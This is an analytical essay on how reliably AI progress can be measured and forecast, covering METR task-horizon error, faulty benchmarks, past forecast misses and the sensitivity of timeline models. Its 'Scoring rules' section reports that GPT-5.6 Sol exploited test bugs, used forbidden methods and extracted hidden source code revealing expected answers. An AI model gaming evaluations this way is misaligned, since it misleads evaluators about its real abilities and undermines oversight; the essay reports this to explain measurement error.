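The slope can still be wrong, because a shared error cancels only if it changes the measured horizons of old and new models by the same factor. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, so the gap between them grew from four doublings to almost six. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

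The Epoch Capabilities Index spreads this risk over many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3, and a later edition of the index gives it 142.7. By Naam's rule of thumb, that change is less than a tenth of a doubling. However, one model is weak evidence that the index is stable, and even a stable index can be wrong if its benchmarks share a flaw.

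### Scoring rules

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on the January suite. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calls such behavior cheating, and the measured horizon depends mainly on how evaluators count it.

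| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. Each rule has a defect. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with ability it did not show. Discarding those attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model at this level.

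METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend. That conclusion is reasonable, but a forecaster who uses it as new evidence for the trend is partly counting the trend twice.

More attempts would not narrow this range. Cheating would have little effect on the trend if all models cheated equally often, but some cheat more often than others, and METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often they do.

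### Test conditions

Evaluators run a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, passes on its actions and manages what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

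The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. Someone who wants to know what OpenAI's whole system can do may prefer 99.9%. A forecaster who took 62.7% from one source and 99.9% from another would chart a jump in ability that never happened.

The harness sometimes matters less than this. METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old and new evaluation software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed. Two of the five did significantly better on the old software. These changes are small compared with the sampling error and go in different directions, so much of the effect should average out over many models.

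Published comparisons often mix scores obtained under different test conditions. Journal du Net's comparison of Opus 5.5 and Astra takes its Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent operator that runs every model under the same harness. Both models scored 59.6%. But on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Opus 5.5's score of 81.8% comes from Anthropic itself. Its eight-point lead over Astra on that test may partly reflect how each company ran it.

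### Faulty items

Some test items have wrong answers, unclear instructions or scoring programs that reject good work. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The new version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. Experts wrote and checked these problems, so errors are probably at least as common in benchmarks that received less attention.

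SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and automatic tests decide whether a model has fixed each one. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an audit, published by OpenAI in February 2026, of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The same rate probably does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose ones that models often failed. But those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, so a system that fixed every problem correctly could score as little as 84%.

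The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores. The two errors don't necessarily cancel out, because the flawed tests lower every model's score, while the benefit from training depends on what each developer's data contained. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

In January, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, usually because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to exploit or the scoring was wrong.

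Faulty items distort benchmark results more as models improve, because they can account for a larger share of the remaining failures. A model that solves 30% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified fails 350, and flawed tests can explain fewer than a quarter of those failures. A model that solves 80% fails only 100, and flawed tests could explain most of them.

### Ceilings

Better models also leave evaluators with fewer failures to learn from. METR assumes that a model with horizon h solves a task of length t with probability

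p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a test has n independent tasks of one length and β is known, the standard error of the horizon, in doublings, is approximately

1 / (β · ln 2 · √(n·p(1 − p)))

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. With 100 tasks, the standard error in ability is then 0.3 doublings for a model that solves half of them, 0.6 for one that solves 90% and 1.7 for one that solves 99%. It grows even though the standard error of the score falls from five percentage points to one, because near the top a single percentage point corresponds to a large difference in ability.

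METR's published intervals show the same pattern. The table gives each as a standard deviation in doublings, calculated as in the earlier worked example. The first four rows use METR's January figures, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is as reported in the newsletter Understanding AI.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Standard deviation in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 0.44 |
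| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 0.95 |

Most of the widening is upwards. The upper limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.8 times the estimate, and for Opus 4.6 it is 5.5 times. When METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, it added a notice that its task suite cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

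The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, and the intervals do not include this uncertainty. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Its analysis in March suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Estimates for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

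Near the ceiling, small statistical choices also have large effects. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. This raised the 50% horizons of recent strong models by up to 20% and tended to lower those of weak ones, so the mistake made progress look faster than it was.

Opus 4.6's measured time horizon would be shorter if the model did better on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve of success rate against task length. Because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

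METR also recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. Most of the reasonable alternative analyses METR tried give a lower result that is still within the published interval, so the 12-hour estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

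The ceiling delays the point at which uncertainty about the rate of progress overtakes measurement error. With Opus 4.6's error in place of the Opus 4.5 error used in the earlier calculation, that point comes after ten months instead of six under the wide range of rates, and after more than three years instead of 22 months under the narrow range. Measurement error grows over the life of a test as models improve.

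Longer tasks can reverse that growth. METR's January expansion raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the expanded suite "nearly saturated". In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities before its release on five selected tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. The capability update by Kinniment and colleagues in November used much longer tasks, which are harder to time because a person may need weeks to finish one.

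### Connection to real work

A precise score can still be a poor guide to useful work. Some newer benchmarks, such as GDPval, which covers professional tasks, imitate paid work. Zhu used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026 to test whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that general tests miss. The main analysis covered 96 configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of them economic.

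One common factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and models released later tended to score higher on it. Under a rule Zhu fixed in advance, the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three separate factors explained 81%. That improvement was statistically clear with linear methods but reversed with decision-tree methods. It was no larger for the economic benchmarks than for the rest.

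A single index predicts economic benchmark scores fairly well. This is partly because newer models do better at almost everything, since release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variance. The eleven predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, so it is unclear how well academic tests alone would predict the scores. More importantly, the results cannot show whether a model with a high GDPval score does a professional's job well, because the study measures performance only with tests.

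Kwa and colleagues gave AI agents real programming issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these issues as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. Measured in maintainers' time, the agents' time horizon would be about two to four doublings shorter. Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on cleaner ones.

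If that holds, a forecaster can subtract a fixed number of doublings and keep the trend's slope. How many to subtract depends on who judges the work. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when it is scored automatically. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), an article on METR's research, reports that project maintainers reject half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests, citing poor quality and broken conventions.

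Naam disputes that the gap between benchmark results and actual work is fixed. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. A growing gap would act like an error in the rate of progress, making forecasts less accurate the further ahead they look. Naam's evidence comes from actual work rather than benchmarks, but it covers four months at one company, and staff may have begun to give agents harder work during that time, so it is too early to prefer his growth rate.

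The gap is probably widest for work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have had most success training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. The error is therefore likely to recur across models and benchmarks, and averaging more of them will not remove it.

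Present capability is hard to measure even with access to a company's internal data. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast relies partly on the company's own benchmark index. According to Infobae, METR warned that this index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and an individual's speed can differ from the company's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

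## What past forecasts got wrong

The pattern of misses in past forecasts helps to identify their cause. Averaging the forecasts of 421 people shrinks their independent errors about twentyfold but does not remove the errors they share. A large miss by such a group therefore has to come from something its members shared, such as a wrong starting value, a wrong rate of progress, a wrong model or an event that none of them expected.

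### Forecasts that have come due

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 7%, and the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. A Google model reached 50.3% within the first year. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the first year's results lay in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. Some of those distributions were too narrow because the software limited how much spread people could enter, according to a participant who commented on *AI forecasting one year in*. This may be why the result on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell outside the 90% range. The participant thought the MATH score would very likely have been a surprise anyway, and *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) also described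 progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. So far 38 of the 172 questions have known outcomes, which the institute analyses in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of them concerned AI: three benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

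Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys scientists, economists, executives and superforecasters. Its results on coding and task horizons appear in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals and reports that half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

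In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored the early part of the scenario.

The table gives median forecasts, except for the Olympiad, where it gives a probability, and *AI 2027*, which has a single storyline.

| Forecasters | Question | Lead time | Forecast | Outcome |
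|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest | MATH score in June 2025 | 4 years | 52% | 50.3% by 2022 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 3 years | 2.3% chance | Gold in July 2025 |
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath | 1 year | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 1 year | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified | 1 year | 88% | 80.9% |
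| AI Digest respondents | OSWorld (computer use) | 1 year | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 1 year | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 1 year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest respondents | Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 1 year | 2% | 0.6% |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | A few months | 85% | 74.5% |
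| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 1 year | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP experts | 80% task horizon at the end of 2026 | 8 months | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

### Wrong starting values and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which AI Digest's respondents forecast too high a score, and *AI 2027* also overestimated it. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests that may have limited honest scores to as low as 84%, which is below both forecasts. That limit isn't firm, since models have collectively solved 87% of the problems, possibly because they had seen some in training. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions held scores down and cites error rates of 5% to 10%, compared with the 16% the audit implies. If the audit is right, much of the forecasting error came from faulty tests rather than slower progress.

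The revenue forecast started from an outdated baseline. AI Digest told respondents that the three companies had annualised revenue of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected 3.4-fold growth from the old baseline, while revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold from the true one. The forecast was too low by 0.93 doublings, of which the old baseline accounts for 0.45 and the underestimate of growth for 0.48, so the two errors contributed about equally at a lead time of one year.

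A mistaken starting value also explains one of the worst grades for *AI 2027*, on how much AI speeds up software research. The scenario came out before METR published a trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project now thinks that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, and that the speed-up reached about that level in late 2025.

Chance can affect scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the relevant set had only 15 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14%, the experts' median forecast, would solve five or more about one time in 20. A lucky score is even more likely when the forecast is about the best of many models. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated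 it* (Todd, 2026) gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025. That is eight problems on a set of the same size, and a 14% model would solve that many only about once in 3,000 attempts, so sampling noise cannot plausibly explain a miss of that size.

### Wrong rates of progress

When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% task horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's average since 2019. At the rate of METR's corrected trend since 2023, a doubling every 129 days, the horizon would have reached about six hours by the end of the year.

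On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. That single update covered nearly nine-tenths of the doublings that the median expert expected over eight months. METR's November results probably passed the forecast by a wide margin. If the best model's 50% horizon is now a working week, as Faisal reports at second hand, and 80% horizons are still about five times shorter, the 80% horizon is around eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert did not expect that until 2030. The miss would be 1.2 doublings, which is only 1.3 to 1.6 times the measurement error of models near the ceiling of METR's earlier suite, so this result on its own could still be noise.

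Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the superforecasters' errors in the tournament and a weak one for the experts'. If the four AI outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would occur. They were not independent, because a better language model raises every score. If the outcomes always occurred together, the chance would equal the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 0.2% and 8.6%.

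The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as expected if much of the individual error was independent, but the median did not beat the algorithm either. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so the comparison favors simple rules like this one.

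Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, says he made the same error. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panel members' forecasts. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark in June may have contributed to the increase. But the correction affected 42% of the problems, so a system that scores 94% must have solved unaffected problems that make up roughly half of the benchmark.

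Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve, reading a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step. Near the bottom of a logistic curve, that rise represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. This structural error makes progress on a new, difficult benchmark look slow until shortly before the score rises sharply.

A wrong growth rate caused a larger error over a longer period in a model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. She used trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms to estimate when AI would become transformative. The blogger Scott Alexander's review of the model, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, finds that it was about right on spending and hardware prices. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. The difference is 1.2 doublings a year, which compounds to a factor of 65 after five years.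 Cotra had taken the 30% figure mainly from a study of one older image-recognition task, and had said it was the input she was least sure of. Her spending forecast was more accurate, even though spending depends on what companies choose to do.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when he began writing, according to his co-author in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The AI Futures Project calculated that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, if the scenario is otherwise right, an event it placed two years ahead would take about 37 months.

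That grade is less precise than it looks. The team averaged categories of predictions, and averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the team's published graph, which contained an error. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), the team raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including one for SWE-bench that had scored badly.

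Forecasters with different views of AI were wrong about the rate of progress, some too low and others too high. Forecasts made in 2021, 2022 and 2025 all underestimated progress on benchmarks. One unexpected breakthrough could have made a whole group's forecasts too low, but it could not have caused the misses in all three years. The main exception is AI Digest's survey, in which the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. Its respondents had chosen to follow AI closely, and LEAP's broader panel did worse.

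### Decisions and definitions

In 2021 Kokotajlo forecast the next five years of AI (described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*). He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He also expected AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years later than it did. His errors about the government's decision and the technical advance were similar in size.

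*AI 2027* expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and prioritize acquiring computing power. Its authors now consider that section a miss. Company decisions also affected some of AI Digest's questions. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. A question about the persuasion rating has no answer because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. Some respondents forecast low scores on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high ones.

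Decisions by governments and companies explain few of the scored misses, but forecasters have rarely been asked to predict such decisions. The AI Futures team has now stated that its forecasts assume AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, nobody will be able to score those forecasts directly.

Whether a forecast was right can depend on the test used to judge it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that in 2025 Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two. In July 2026 the institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark (Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). On a test run by the forecasting site Metaculus,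 professionals were still slightly ahead in September (Wilson, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, 2026). Cowen's forecast looks much better than Silver's on either test, but only the institute's benchmark shows a tie between AI and skilled humans.

### Ability and its effects

Several forecasts underestimated AI revenue, although people often assume that forecasters overestimate how much the world will use AI and underestimate what it can do. Cotra, who placed third in AI Digest's survey, reports in Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. *AI 2027* also overestimated capabilities and underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion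 by the end of 2026, and Todd puts them at $100 billion by July.

AI use at work also grew faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

Some forecasts overestimated how much AI would affect public opinion and politics. AI Digest's respondents predicted that about three times as many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem as actually did, and the AI Futures team says its biggest predictive error was on the same kind of measure. In 2021, Kokotajlo forecast an increase in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. A company's revenue can rise as soon as customers find a product useful, but for AI to become a top public priority, it must also displace the economy, immigration and other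 worries. Epoch AI adds that forecasters had better data on benchmarks than on social effects.

Forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI but were too optimistic about some other technologies, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the underestimates. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

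### Forecasts that have moved

The dates forecast for general AI have not arrived yet, but revisions to the forecasts offer indirect evidence of their accuracy. Forecasters who use all the available information should not be able to predict whether their next revision will move the date earlier or later, because they would already have included any change they could predict. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that earlier forecasts gave too little weight to the evidence. On Metaculus, the estimated wait for general AI has fallen from 50 years to five, counted from 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. That change is far too large to be noise in measuring current systems.

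More recent revisions have gone in both directions. The AI Futures forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, after capabilities fell behind their scenario, and then slightly earlier by August 2026. These changes look more like responses to new evidence than a persistent bias, though they come from only a handful of people.

### Lead times beyond a few years

The forecasts settled so far overrepresent those that predicted progress too late. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. An AI system appears to have done so in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet validated the result. If it holds up, the estimate was about 28 years too late. But a forecast for 2054 can be settled in 2026 only if the event happens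 early. If a forecast for 2054 is too early, that will not be clear until after 2054.

Bold predictions with short deadlines have the opposite bias, since they are usually settled when the deadline passes without the predicted event. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous site that collects the most publicized claims, lists four of five settled predictions as failures. The failures include the claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

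Forecasting questions about benchmarks are biased because the people who write them tend to choose tests that current models fail. When the best score is 2%, as on FrontierMath in December 2024, a forecast has far more room to be too low than too high. The best score rose to 24% about a week after Cotra registered her forecast.

Very little evidence covers lead times beyond five years. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI from Metaculus, with lead times from six months to over six years. Only 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023, so none of those can have had a lead time much over four years. Research outside AI suggests that accuracy can fall at much shorter lead times. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could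 60 days ahead (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested much longer lead times in a 2023 study. They scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and national borders, up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on proliferation but not on borders. On topics where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts, accuracy fell faster as the lead time grew. AI changes faster than borders and nuclear arsenals do, so forecasts about it may lose accuracy sooner.

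Short-term accuracy is not an obvious guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust, either. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk by 2100.

More of Cotra's forecasts resolve on 31 December 2026. She predicted that the longest 50% task horizon would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, which is roughly the horizon now reported. She also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached that total by July. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after participants answered them.

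## What drives the spread in quantitative models

Forecasters who build a quantitative model of AI progress have to write down their assumptions, so anyone can change one and see how far the forecast moves. Most of these models forecast a date, such as when AI will be able to do all of a company's programming. Published 80% intervals range from about two years wide to more than fifty. The intervals are for different events, but much of the difference in width comes from what the modellers allowed to vary.

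### How a sensitivity analysis works

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. The modeller sets every input to its central value, changes one to a low and then a high value, and records how much the output changes. This is quick and the results are easy to read, but it doesn't show the effect of changing two inputs together.

Suppose a milestone slips by ten years only if growth in computing power slows and better algorithms also become harder to find, and that these are independent events, each with a 30% chance. An analysis that changes one input at a time, from a baseline in which neither happens, would show no effect from either, even though there is a 9% chance of a ten-year delay.

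Variance-based methods vary all the inputs at once. The modeller runs the model on thousands of random combinations of inputs, which is called a Monte Carlo simulation, and asks how much of the variance in the output Y each input X explains:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

This first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the value of X. The total index adds the share from every interaction that involves X. In the example, the delay has a variance of 100 × 0.09 × 0.91, or 8.19. Computing power and algorithms each explain 23% of it on their own. The remaining 54% comes from their interaction, so each has a total index of 77%.

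These methods need a probability distribution for every input, and the standard version assumes the inputs are independent. They also cannot measure the importance of anything the modeller held fixed. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* offers 10,000 random runs of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, but ranks the inputs with what it calls a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test influential AI forecasting models and publish full sensitivity analyses, as they do for climate and macroeconomic models.

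### Extending the trend in task horizons

Kwa and colleagues extended METR's trend to estimate when an AI system would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often take about that long to start producing value, so a system at this level might be able to learn the context of a job. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval that began in mid-2028 and spanned about two years.

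The sensitivity figure has one row for each source of noise, showing the dates that result from 10,000 random changes to the data. Three rows redraw the tasks, the attempts or the models in the sample. Another multiplies every human working time by a random error, another varies the weighting of tasks and the settings of the curve fit, and another uses only the trend from 2024 and 2025.

All of these rows assume that horizons grow exponentially, that the trend they start from continues, and that the test tasks represent real work. According to the figure's caption, most of the uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, but the figure shows neither. The interval is narrow because the data determine the long-run growth rate quite well. Going from the 110-minute horizon of OpenAI's o3 to one month takes 6.5 doublings. Those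 doublings take 3.0 years if the doubling time is 166 days and 4.3 years if it is 240 days, the two ends of its 95% interval.

The median date in the row for 2024 and 2025 was much earlier, in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this forecast because it was based on only seven models, but so far it looks like the better one. If the best system now has a horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports at second hand, the horizon will reach one month in mid-2027. Even if growth slowed to a doubling every seven months, the date would be early 2028, still before the 80% interval begins. The calculation accounted carefully for noise in the data, but within two years a change in the growth rate mattered more.

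### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lets the trend change. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The calculation starts from METR's trend but measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The forecaster chooses the task horizon that an automated coder would need, and the trend gives the effective compute at which AI would reach it. The model then projects how fast effective compute will grow, given the company's chips, its staff and the research that AI does. Later stages cover AI that chooses research directions as well as the best people, and then superintelligence.

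In December 2025, the model produced a median date of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062 with the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. After adjusting for what the model omits, he gave a median of mid-2032 and an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. That interval is nearly 30 times as wide as the one Kwa and colleagues published, and almost all of the extra width is on the late side.

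Forecasts can move by decades depending on one input, which sets whether each doubling of the task horizon takes more or less effective compute than the last. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a METR research note by Thomas Kwa, this input alone can shift the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo found that replacing his accelerating curve with an exponential one delayed his forecast by five years, to 2034.

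The AI Futures Project argues that growth in AI's task horizon must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. But this argument does not establish when the faster growth begins, and it could begin after AI has automated coding.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, criticised the earlier version of the model in 2025. Much of the criticism concerned the accelerating curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a broadly sympathetic response, also calls the curve unjustified, and its writer had set the chance of such growth to about zero when trying out the code. The choice of curve matters so much because, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon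 becomes infinite after 40 months, whether today's systems can handle tasks of one minute or one week.

### How the model changed in 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New data explained part of the change. Both had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

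Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% task horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a constant four months per doubling. In December he had wondered whether one month would be enough or whether the requirement was closer to 100 years. Measuring task horizons can't settle this, because the answer depends on how well the test tasks represent a programmer's job.

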